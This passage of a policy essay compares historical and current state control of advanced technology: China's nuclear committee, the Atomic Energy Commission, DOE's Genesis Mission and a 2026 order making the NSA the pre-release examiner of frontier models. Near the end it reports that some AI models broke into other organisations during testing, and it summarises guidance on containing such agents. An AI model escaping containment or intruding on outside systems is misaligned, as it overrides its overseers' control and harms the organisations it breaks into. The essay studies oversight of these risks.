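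The committee's office helped because it could assign seven departments to fix one institute's shortage without asking the Politburo about each one. The official history names no ministry that stalled or sent its worst engineers. It is hard to believe that none did in a country with such severe shortages, and the history probably leaves them out partly because it was written to celebrate the programme.

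### Who decided to test

In April 1964 the committee put Zhang Aiping, a deputy chief of the army's General Staff, in charge of preparing the test, and he reported directly to Zhou. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a 2019 book by the political scientist Taylor Fravel, describes a special telephone line between the test site and Zhou's office. It also describes a debate at the committee's ninth meeting, on 16 and 17 September, over whether to test in October or the following spring.

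Zhou's letter to Mao four days later, *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964), includes a third option, which was to delay the test for strategic reasons until a second set of bases and the production of missiles and warheads were ready. Zhou asked for a decision by 24 September because a test that year would need at least twenty days of preparation. The committee had narrowed the choice to three options, two of them with dates, but Mao made the decision. He remarked that if the bomb would scare people, it was better to test it early.

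In his letter of 11 October, *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), Zhou let the site commanders choose any time from 15 to 20 October for the test, depending on the weather. He put the General Staff in charge of air defence, and Liu Jie in charge of secrecy and of moving documents and equipment to safety.

Zhou had limited advance knowledge of the date to eight people, all of them party or military leaders. Nobody else could review the decision. The committee's authority came from a Politburo decision and its resources came through the state plan, so only the people who had ordered the programme could stop it.

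### Missiles, satellites and the Cultural Revolution

Soon after the test, Zhou passed on a new schedule from the party leadership: a bomb dropped from an aircraft in 1965, a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The weapons institute, which had been aiming to test a hydrogen bomb in 1968, tested one on 17 June 1967.

Chen writes that after the atomic and hydrogen bombs had worked, Zhou delegated approval of nuclear work to the Second Ministry. Nie's commission and the Defence Industry Office each took responsibility for part of it, and the committee turned to strategic missiles and satellites. People now call the whole effort "two bombs, one satellite". The Paper (2015), a Chinese news site, explains that the two "bombs" were originally the atomic bomb and the missile, and that the first later came to include the hydrogen bomb. China launched its first satellite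 in April 1970.

The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign, begun in 1966, against supposed enemies within the party and the state, damaged some of this work much more than the rest. The committee had approved a nuclear submarine reactor in 1965, with a land-based version due by 1970. Two years after construction started, builders had finished only the earthworks for the main building and none of the 14 main laboratories. In August 1967 the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sent a special letter urging everyone involved to cooperate. In July 1968 Mao ordered soldiers to help with construction. The work then sped up, and the reactor was ready for testing in April 1970. The committee's approval had not been enough to protect this project, and the military leadership and Mao had to step in.

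China continued its weapons tests, and on 27 October 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated areas. Mao and Zhou had authorised the launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* corrects an American journalist who had blamed the Red Guards, the young militants of the Cultural Revolution, and suggested that the launch might have been unauthorised. The chain of command therefore worked, but it carried an order that most governments would have thought reckless, and no outside body could object.

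The committee's history in the 1970s is harder to follow. NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes Deng Xiaoping and Zhang Aiping as members when they discussed weapons priorities with the physicist Zhu Guangya in 1978 and 1979. So either the committee survived the Cultural Revolution or party leaders had revived it by then. Deng was about to become China's paramount leader, and his membership suggests that the committee still had the rank to settle disputes.

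### How much the committee explains

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the programme's success to steady party support, efficient organisation at every level, and protection from Mao's interventions. The first two explanations fit the Qinghai base well. The third is doubtful, since Mao approved the two-year plan, chose to test early and had to rescue the submarine reactor from a campaign he had started.

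The timing also limits how much of the programme's success can be credited to the committee. By the end of 1962, when the committee had existed for only weeks, the weapons institute had a systematic understanding of how an implosion bomb would work and had finished three major sets of experiments. The Second Ministry had produced usable uranium hexafluoride, the gas that an enrichment plant processes, two years earlier. China had fired its first missile, a copied design, in November 1960. In the lecture that The Paper reports, the historian Wang Zuoyue treats the bombs and satellite as products of the 1956 science plan. The committee probably shortened the last stage of a programme that was already making progress.

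Soviet help accounts for another part. Under a 1955 agreement, Moscow supplied an experimental reactor and a cyclotron, and Chinese scientists trained in the Soviet Union. More importantly, the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly finished and had most of its equipment when the Soviet advisers left. Builders had completed only the excavation and concrete base for the reactor that was to make plutonium. The Second Ministry concentrated on Lanzhou and stopped work on the reactor. Lanzhou produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, whereas the reactor did not need its fuel until the end of 1966. The gap partly reflects the ministry's decision to prioritise Lanzhou, which it made because the Soviet Union had left that plant much closer to completion.

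Accounts differ on how much this help mattered. The official history emphasises broken promises and self-reliance, although it acknowledges that Soviet data informed the first design studies in 1960. *China Builds the Bomb*, the standard Western history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, calls the Soviet role critical at first but concludes that China did most of the work without foreign help, according to Publishers Weekly's review. These positions are compatible, because China designed the bomb itself while finishing a plant that might have taken it many more years to build without Soviet help.

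The accounts also disagree about who deserves credit for the programme. Feigenbaum's *China's Techno-Warriors* (2003) puts the military at the centre of China's emergence as a modern state and traces its influence into the economy. Fravel emphasises top party leaders' control over the weapons, and Chen gives much of the credit to the Academy's institutes, more than thirty of which took part. The committee's membership supports Fravel's view of who was in command, since two marshals and three generals served under a civilian premier. It is weaker evidence of who did the work, most of which happened in institutes and factories that the committee rarely had to deal with.

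The programme's cost is difficult to state in money. *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63* (July 1963) judged that the programme was diverting scarce scientists and technology from the rest of the economy. The American intelligence agencies behind it admitted large gaps in their information. They thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou, where the official history places a fuel factory. But Chen's account from the Chinese side confirms the diversion. Once weapons had priority, work on nuclear power, medicine and agriculture stopped or shrank.

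The Great Leap Forward is the strongest evidence against crediting the bomb programme's success to its method. The same leaders concentrated the country's labour on steel and grain, causing a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The campaign also called for the whole country to take part in atomic research. Small institutes multiplied, and the government merged many of them into a few centres in 1961 and 1962. The bomb programme differed from the Leap in having a narrow goal that other countries had already shown to be possible. Its results could also be tested physically, so officials could not fake the production of weapons-grade uranium as local officials had faked harvests during the Leap.

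Even under those conditions, work was sometimes slow. The Second Ministry began developing an improved machine for enriching uranium in the 1960s, with help from more than 100 organisations in 13 provinces and cities. The ministry did not settle the final design until December 1979, after the Cultural Revolution had delayed the testing station and trials had exposed more than 100 major technical problems.

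Chinese officials and scholars nonetheless treat the bomb programme as the model for what they call the whole-nation system, which concentrates party, state, military and industrial resources on one technical goal. *Formation process and contemporary value of "Two Bombs and One Satellite" spirit* (Wang Gong, 2025) traces the official ideals of China's crewed spaceflight, lunar and satellite navigation programmes to that spirit. Chen wants a new version of the whole-nation system for today's major technologies, and attributes the original's speed to a planned economy that let the state allocate money, goods and people centrally. A Chinese committee that wanted to do the same for AI would have to get much of its talent and computing power from private firms.

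## The Department of Energy's laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The plants and laboratories that the civilian Atomic Energy Commission inherited from Groves in 1947 now belong to the Department of Energy. In November 2025 President Trump gave the department the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, which he compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. The department is an obvious candidate to house an AI headquarters because it has spent decades guarding secrets and managing huge sites. But private companies train the most capable models it uses, and Congress has so far refused much of the money the department wants.

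### A civilian agency with a monopoly

Congress first had to decide whether soldiers or civilians would control atomic energy. The Truman administration initially backed a bill, written in the War Department, that would have kept the military closely involved. Several senators resisted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a history of the committee that later oversaw the programme. One of them, the first-term senator Brien McMahon, won the chair of a special Senate committee on atomic energy, and his own bill became law in August 1946. Gosling calls the outcome a victory for supporters of civilian authority.

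The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five full-time commissioners in charge of the Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent, eventually for staggered five-year terms, and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A general manager, also a presidential appointee, handled administration.

The armed forces lost command of the programme but could still object to the commission's decisions. The commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee on bombs, material for military research and weapons secrets. If the committee thought a decision harmed the armed forces, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy, either of whom could refer the dispute to the president for a final decision. The commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. He also decided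 how many weapons to hand over to the military. A government could divide AI work the same way, with a civilian agency training models and the armed forces receiving only those that the president released.

The act also gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material, whoever had produced it, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Congress cancelled patents that were useful only for weapons or for making such material. The government had to compensate owners for what it took, and an owner who rejected its offer received half the sum at once and could sue for more. The commission could not license an industrial use of atomic energy until Congress had had a report on it for ninety days. An equivalent law for AI might make the weights of any model above some level of ability state property. Such a law was fairly easy to pass in 1946 because the government had paid for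 nearly all the plants. AI companies would have far more to lose, and the compensation could be enormous.

Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for oversight. It had nine members from each chamber, of whom no more than five could belong to the same party. All atomic bills went to it, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike the few leaders who had approved the wartime money with little scrutiny, the joint committee could call witnesses, demand documents and hire experts, and it saw restricted data that other committees could not.

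The Congressional Research Service reports that scholars have called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy perhaps the most powerful committee in the history of Congress, but attributes much of that power to personalities and circumstances rather than to the committee's design. One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and with saving the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* from hostile admirals. The committee seems to have been very good at finding out what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing, and more inclined to push it forward than to hold it back. A similar committee for AI would solve the problem of uninformed legislators, but it might not include anyone willing to call for a halt.

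The monopoly lasted eight years. In 1954 Congress let private companies into nuclear power and told the commission to regulate them, so the same agency both promoted the industry and regulated it. By the 1960s critics were complaining that its radiation rules were too lax. According to the Department of Energy's *Corporate Overview* (2021), Congress passed a law in 1974 that abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave weapons and energy research to another new agency. The Department of Energy absorbed the second agency in 1977. Since 2000 a semi-autonomous body inside the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has run the weapons work. An AI headquarters that built its own models and also licensed everyone else's would have the same conflict of interest as the commission.

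### How a contractor runs a government laboratory

The department has 17 national laboratories, nearly all government-owned and contractor-operated. It owns Argonne, a typical laboratory near Chicago, and decides what Argonne's research programmes are for. UChicago Argonne LLC, a company linked to the University of Chicago, runs the laboratory day to day. The director and scientists work for that company and are not civil servants. Across the department, about 13,000 federal employees oversee more than 95,000 contractor employees.

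Congress funds the laboratory through the department, which reimburses the operator's costs and pays it a fee. The operator pays its staff. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts* explains that the wartime Army designed this arrangement to recruit the best scientific and technical people. The arrangement also lets the government set objectives and control security, safety and spending.

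The government can also block people from seeing secrets. Under the 1946 act, a contractor had to agree in writing not to let anyone see restricted data until the FBI had investigated that person's character, associations and loyalty and the commission had approved access. The contractor could hire whomever it liked, but anyone who failed the check could not do secret work. The act also required contractors to accept frequent inspections and barred them from subcontracting without permission. It allowed the death penalty for the worst offences, such as passing secrets with intent to injure the United States.

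An operator that performs badly can lose the laboratory. Argonne's 2006 contract ran for five years, and the operator could earn up to fifteen more, one year at a time. At least every five years, the department also reviews whether it still needs each laboratory. The energy secretary then decides whether to extend the operator's contract or open it to competition, and answers to Congress for the result.

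It is debatable how much this worries the operators. When the Office of Science compiled its list of contracts, Stanford had run its accelerator laboratory since 1962, and the research organisation Battelle had run Pacific Northwest since 1965. Neither had ever faced a competition for its contract, possibly because both had performed well. But the Congressional Research Service briefing *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) lists contracts awarded without competition among the recurring disputes about such laboratories, along with "mission creep", their spread into work outside their original purpose.

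The arrangement suits AI quite well in one respect, because a frontier company could run a laboratory for the state with its own managers, staff and pay scales, while the government owned the data centre and the weights trained there. Ownership of what the company brought in would be harder to settle. Its engineers would use the same training methods for the government's model and for the one it sold, so the two sides would have to agree on who owned each improvement.

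### What the Genesis order set up

Trump launched the Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The energy secretary, Chris Wright, must carry out the Mission within the department. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the White House science office, provides "general leadership" and brings in other agencies. The order also let the secretary put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the Mission.

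This is a much looser chain of command than Groves had. Kratsios can issue guidance to other agencies, but they take part only as far as their own missions and budgets allow. The order doesn't specify who decides if he and Wright disagree, so presumably the president would.

The laboratories' main product under the Genesis Mission is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that links supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models and, eventually, robotic laboratories. A researcher signs on once, picks a model through a "Model Access Gateway" and starts work without waiting for a purchase to go through. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* quotes an Oak Ridge manager who describes the single sign-on as both an administrative and a technical challenge, which is plausible because every laboratory has a different operator.

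The order set deadlines in days from its signing. The dates below follow from that count.

| Due | Task | Known result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges | The department announced 26 in February; the list had 33 by July |
| 22 February | Identify available computing resources | The order required no public list |
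| 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others securely | Teams had prepared hundreds of datasets by November |
| 22 July | Review laboratories that AI could direct through robots | The order required no public review |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | The department showed a video of it on 22 July |
| 24 November | Report to the president | Gil's office issued a first-anniversary progress report |

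The department clearly produced a list of challenges and something it could call a platform. Its other results are harder to judge. The demonstration came a month early, but it was a recording, played after several delays, and some of the audience felt let down. A recording doesn't show that a system works reliably for outside users. Several deadlines covered internal plans, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the department met them. In November Gil said a huge amount of work remained to make old datasets usable by AI.

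The order's subject is also narrower than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil complains that people focus too much on the AI and forget that its purpose is to help with science and engineering. The 33 challenges include fusion power, critical minerals and a faster way to design weapons components. None of this requires the department to train a frontier model, and the order gives it no power over companies that do, so it can't license or inspect their work or stop a training run. The Institute for Law & AI describes the order as an organisational and planning framework, and sees a chance to modernise oversight of research that could also cause harm. Biology is the obvious worry, because the platform is supposed to connect AI agents to automated laboratories.

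### Money, promised and actual

The order provided no budget and made the work depend on money from Congress. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission* records an initial $320 million in December 2025. In March 2026 the department invited research teams to compete for another $293 million, and by July it had allocated $250 million of that to 278 teams, an average of about $900,000 each. By October the first year's cohort had grown to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" has been the executive branch's official term for AI in general since September.

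Other agencies promised much larger sums. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports combined commitments of more than $5 billion from 20 agencies in July, although FedScoop put the number of agencies at about 15 in November. The Pentagon expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. But each agency brings its own projects along with its money, and Gil probably could not redirect much of the money.

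FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The laboratories were running on the previous year's funding under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil said that lack of money was limiting the Mission, and that he had no bigger priority in his life than Congress.

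A much-repeated figure of $1 billion for the Mission's budget doesn't match any of this. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, took it from a report by the news agency UPI, which said that Japan would provide half. The executive order gives no total. The nearest official number is the $1.2 billion request for a single office, which Congress turned down. The even split suggests a joint fund for shared research rather than the budget of an entire American programme, though this is a guess. Japan's involvement in the Mission is otherwise plausible. CoinGeek describes Japan as the first foreign partner, offering expertise in quantum technology, fusion and biotechnology, and the order calls for international collaboration.

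### Borrowed models

Industry has promised $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. Two dozen technology companies had signed up by the spring of 2026, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and a wider consortium had around 70 members by November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), Gil said in a talk that the acceleration he wants is possible only with access to the largest technology companies' AI supercomputers.

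In May the department chose Reflection AI, a New York start-up, to supply models to all 17 laboratories. Reflection makes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, told Axios's *AI+ Government* (2026) that scientists can't do research on a closed model because they need to take it apart and adapt it. The laboratories will run the models on the department's computers and customise them with its data.

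Hansen, in *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*, describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which usually records an intention rather than a firm order. Reflection had not released an open model when it signed, so the department named a supplier for its most important laboratories before outsiders could test the product. Reflection released its first open model, Beam, in October, according to Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*.

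The division of work is clearer in a second project, Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing that the department announced in July with the company Arcee AI. Laboratory scientists will provide reviewed data, define the tasks and check the results. The company will secure the computing power, train the model and release it (Arcee AI, 2026). In this project, then, the company does nearly everything that makes an organisation a frontier developer. The model will work under sensible limits for a research assistant: people will have to approve its decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and it will get no blanket access to the department's systems.

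Open weights also conflict with the idea of a headquarters. The Atomic Energy Commission owned all fissionable material so that nobody else could build a bomb with it. The Genesis project will publish its weights so that as many researchers as possible can use them, and the department can't take them back afterwards. Research teams also typically keep ownership of what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. This is probably the right policy for ordinary science, since companies and universities would otherwise be less willing to join.

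Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, reports that the NNSA will handle the classified AI work. The best-known private system on the laboratories' classified machines is OpenAI's. In January 2025 the company announced that it would put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories, were to share it, and Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Models are replaced quickly, so the announcement may not describe what runs there in late 2026.

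The government has more control over a company's model when it runs on a government machine than it would through an ordinary subscription. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in its court fight with the Pentagon that it has no means of controlling its models once they are running in classified settings. The supplier can still refuse to provide the next version, which may matter more than the current one because the field moves so fast.

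### Could the department run frontier AI?

The laboratories are short of computers suited to advanced AI. Livermore's El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the world when it opened in late 2024, has about 44,500 accelerator chips. In 2025 xAI had around 200,000 at its site in Memphis, though the chips differ, so the comparison is rough. Livermore also uses El Capitan full-time to simulate nuclear weapons, while xAI could use its site to train and run models. Oak Ridge is adding two systems for AI research, Lux and Discovery.

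Funding makes the gap look harder to close. Reflection, a small company by the industry's standards, already has billion-dollar agreements for computing power, while the Senate's draft would give the whole Mission less than half a billion dollars for a year. The department would need far more than that to compete with the leading companies, and Congress hasn't accepted even this modest amount.

The laboratories have many staff, but very few of them can have trained a frontier model, because the laboratories have never built one. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department's ten science laboratories employ a record 28,445 people. Sandia alone has about 17,000, many more than xAI had when it built its Memphis site. These totals include physicists, chemists, engineers, guards and administrators. The Mission's choice of Arcee to lead the training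 of its own science model suggests that the department knows how few of its staff have experience with frontier models.

The department is strong in the parts of the job that AI companies find hardest. It already has guarded sites, a counterintelligence office and thousands of staff with clearances. Its weapons scientists can judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear device would actually work, which hardly anyone at a private company is allowed to know. It has managed dangerous materials and giant construction projects for decades. Gil's teams also use AI to practise attacking and defending their own systems. A company trying to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to house them at a department site.

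That suggests a more limited role for the department than command. It could build a data centre on guarded federal land and hire a frontier company to operate it, much as the Army hired DuPont to operate Hanford. The department would own the machines, decide who was cleared to enter and be able to shut the site down. The existing contract form already covers most of this, so the government wouldn't need to create a new kind of organisation.

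Even so, the arrangement would give the department authority only at its own sites. Companies could decline the contract and continue training elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't have this problem because the 1946 act made private production of fissionable material a crime. To direct American frontier AI as a whole, the energy secretary would need a comparable statute and a Congress willing to fund the department's new responsibilities. The Genesis Mission as it stands seems unlikely to lead to either, since Gil is still trying to persuade appropriators to fund a science programme that almost nobody opposes.

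## The National Security Agency as examiner of private models

The energy secretary has no say over models that companies train at their own sites, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has had a small say since June 2026. An executive order made the director responsible for deciding which private models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before other outsiders do. A company can still refuse to hand over its model, and the order gives no official the power to block a release.

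### Why a spy agency got the job

The NSA intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the US government's secret networks. It is part of the Defense Department, so its director answers to the defence secretary and, through him, to the president. The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee it, mostly in closed sessions. Its budget is secret, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives a public figure only for the whole national intelligence programme, for which the administration requested $81.9 billion.

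The NSA looks for flaws that software makers have missed, both to attack systems and to defend them, so its staff can judge whether a flaw that a model has found is serious. It also employs mathematicians who design and break codes. Their skills mattered in December 2026, after American AI companies disclosed discoveries that weaken some current encryption. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) describes a joint statement by the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office in the White House, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three bodies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat.

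The NSA sounded more worried in its own advisory. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, it called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told agencies to isolate any national security system they couldn't fix immediately. The two warnings are compatible, because an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them when better methods arrive. Few civilian offices could have checked the companies' claims.

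The NSA also wants to use the models it examines. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The same article cites a *New York Times* report that the agency was trying out Anthropic's Mythos for work on the defences of American military networks and for finding weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA was among the first agencies to get the model. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA had an early version in April, when CISA did not.

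The NSA has a conflict of interest as examiner. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the government can tell the maker or keep it secret and use it for spying. Officials make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which the NSA has a stake. The Senate committee's bill would have the NSA's director judge whether this process can handle AI vulnerabilities and report to Congress.

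### From 90 days to 30

The AI model Mythos prompted the order. In April an early version of the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article also says that an early draft of the order would have made government vetting compulsory. By late May the proposed review was voluntary but could last up to 90 days.

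Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and feared it would weaken the US in its AI race with China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly objected to him in person (Business Standard, *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*). Trump signed on 2 June with a limit of 30 days. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the rest nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

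Sacks called the cut a "game changer". *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes his reasoning that companies could fit a 30-day review alongside their other release preparations, so it wouldn't delay them. He added that lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days.

These accounts explain why Trump dropped the 90 days, but not why officials had proposed them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and officials may have wanted the same amount of time to repair government networks before anyone else outside the company had the model. If so, Trump gave up repair time to protect the companies' release dates.

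### What the order provides

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

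The same three bodies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. Press reports often wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. The difference matters for a model like Mythos, because under the order the government would have had access before any of the organisations in its early-access programme. Anthropic had expanded that programme from about 50 organisations to nearly 200 by the start of June, according to SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026).

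The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for software flaws that AI models find, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and banks, as members. They would agree who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs to distribute first. Taking part is voluntary here too. The Next Web reports that the White House launched a programme called Gold Eagle that summer to coordinate AI-powered cyber defence. Gold Eagle sounds much like the clearinghouse, though it may be separate.

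The order's section on frontier models ends with a clause providing that the section may not be read as authorising compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. This is narrower than the explicit prohibition on compulsory licences that Defense One describes. Powers under other laws remain, and Congress could still create a licence. The order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court, so a developer that disputed the "covered" label could not sue under the order. It adds no funding and depends on money Congress has already provided.

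### One model, from notice to release

Suppose a company has nearly finished a closed model, one that customers can use only through the company's own service, and suspects that the model is much better at hacking than its predecessor.

1. **Notice.** The company asks whether the model will be covered. The government can only invite it to do so, because the order creates no duty to report a model in development.
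2. **Testing.** The NSA runs its classified tests and the director decides. The order sets no deadline for an answer, so a slow decision could delay a company that had chosen to wait for one.
3. **Access.** If the model is covered, the company can hand it over for up to 30 days. This is the main delay in the process, and the company has to agree to it.
4. **First partners.** The company and the government choose together which outside organisations get the model early. Officials can object to a name, but the order doesn't give them the last word.
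5. **Release.** The company can then release the model even if officials think it is dangerous. Under the order they can only ask it to wait.

The government needs some other power to make a company wait. It used one within weeks of the signing, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with foreign nationals. Companies will presumably take that into account when deciding whether to volunteer for review.

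Critics doubt that even the formal process is fully voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, points out that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label, and cannot see or contest the test behind it (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about the order's text. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model that the company won't share, although after release it can sign up like any other customer. So a company that refuses would probably get the label late, if at all. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers or the Commerce Department might treat it as a warning.

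The choice of early partners gives officials more informal influence. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this choice could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this risk realistic. A supplier that has lost one government customer would struggle to refuse the government's advice on who else should get its model.

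### The framework in use

Officials were reviewing models before they had finished writing the rules. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that they worked closely with OpenAI ahead of GPT-5.6's release on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early. OpenAI and Anthropic complained that the reviews were inconsistent and, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*, hoped the framework would make them more predictable.

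A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the August deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August staff went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), those present agreed to the arrangement, while smaller labs were unhappy about not being informed. The administration decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

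Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment where few employees could access it and logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part. Companies were told they should submit versions as close as possible to the public release. Testers would then examine nearly the same model that customers get, but the company would have little time to fix any serious problems the testers found.

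The framework leaves out open-weight models, though officials told the companies they might add them later (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). The omission matters more as open models improve. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July, comes close to the best American systems in some areas. The NSA can download and test such a model without permission once its weights are public, but by then it can't help choose who gets the model first.

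It is unclear which models, if any, have gone through the finished process. On 27 August, Kosiba would not identify the companies in talks with the NSA or say whether any had given it an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" can mean using a company's service, running a copy on a government system, or getting a model for security tests of classified networks. The NSA's Mythos trial is therefore poor evidence that the examination works. It does show how little control the agency has over its supply of models, because parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the government's own export-control dispute with Anthropic.

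The framework also applies too late to cover some of the summer's worst incidents, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during testing, before any release that could have triggered a review. In October the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, issued ten voluntary practices for such cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps including watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that the agents are contained before they resume work, and telling the government, though the guidance does not require companies to report an escape.

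### The June directive and its partnership programme

Days after the order on examining models, the White House issued a separate directive that mostly concerns getting AI into use in the military and the intelligence services. It required agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, give national security staff the most advanced models without delay, and buy from several suppliers so that none became indispensable. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that agencies must also help guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries.

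Axios reported in June that the agencies had 120 days to change their buying rules so that they could adopt new models quickly, and three months to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. They had until October to agree on standard ways of testing AI for national security use. A partnership programme between frontier AI companies and security agencies was also due by October. Its members would share threat intelligence, attack models together to find their weaknesses, and help the companies secure their systems.

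Such a programme could do more to protect model weights than the 30-day review. The NSA may have intercepted a foreign intelligence service's plan to steal the weights when the company doesn't know it is a target. Warnings from the NSA would be useful throughout a model's development, and a company would have an obvious reason to accept them.

It is unclear whether the agencies met the October deadline. The incident practices published that month show the NSA working on the same problems as the developers, but they are advice and don't set up a channel for sharing intelligence. The Senate committee's bill would put part of the idea into law by creating a three-year pilot, run by the NSA's AI Security Center, for sharing intelligence and threat information with frontier developers. The centre would also have to offer company and university researchers a test-bed for AI security work, including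 tests of models before release. Another section would create fellowships that send intelligence staff to technology companies and then bring them back, which would help the NSA learn how frontier labs work without permanently matching their salaries.

The directive worsens the NSA's conflict of interest. The Defense Department must adopt new models as fast as it can, while the NSA, which is part of the department, must decide which of them are dangerous enough to examine. If an NSA finding delayed a model's release, the department would also get the model later, unless it had arranged to receive a copy before release.

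### A secret examiner or a civilian one

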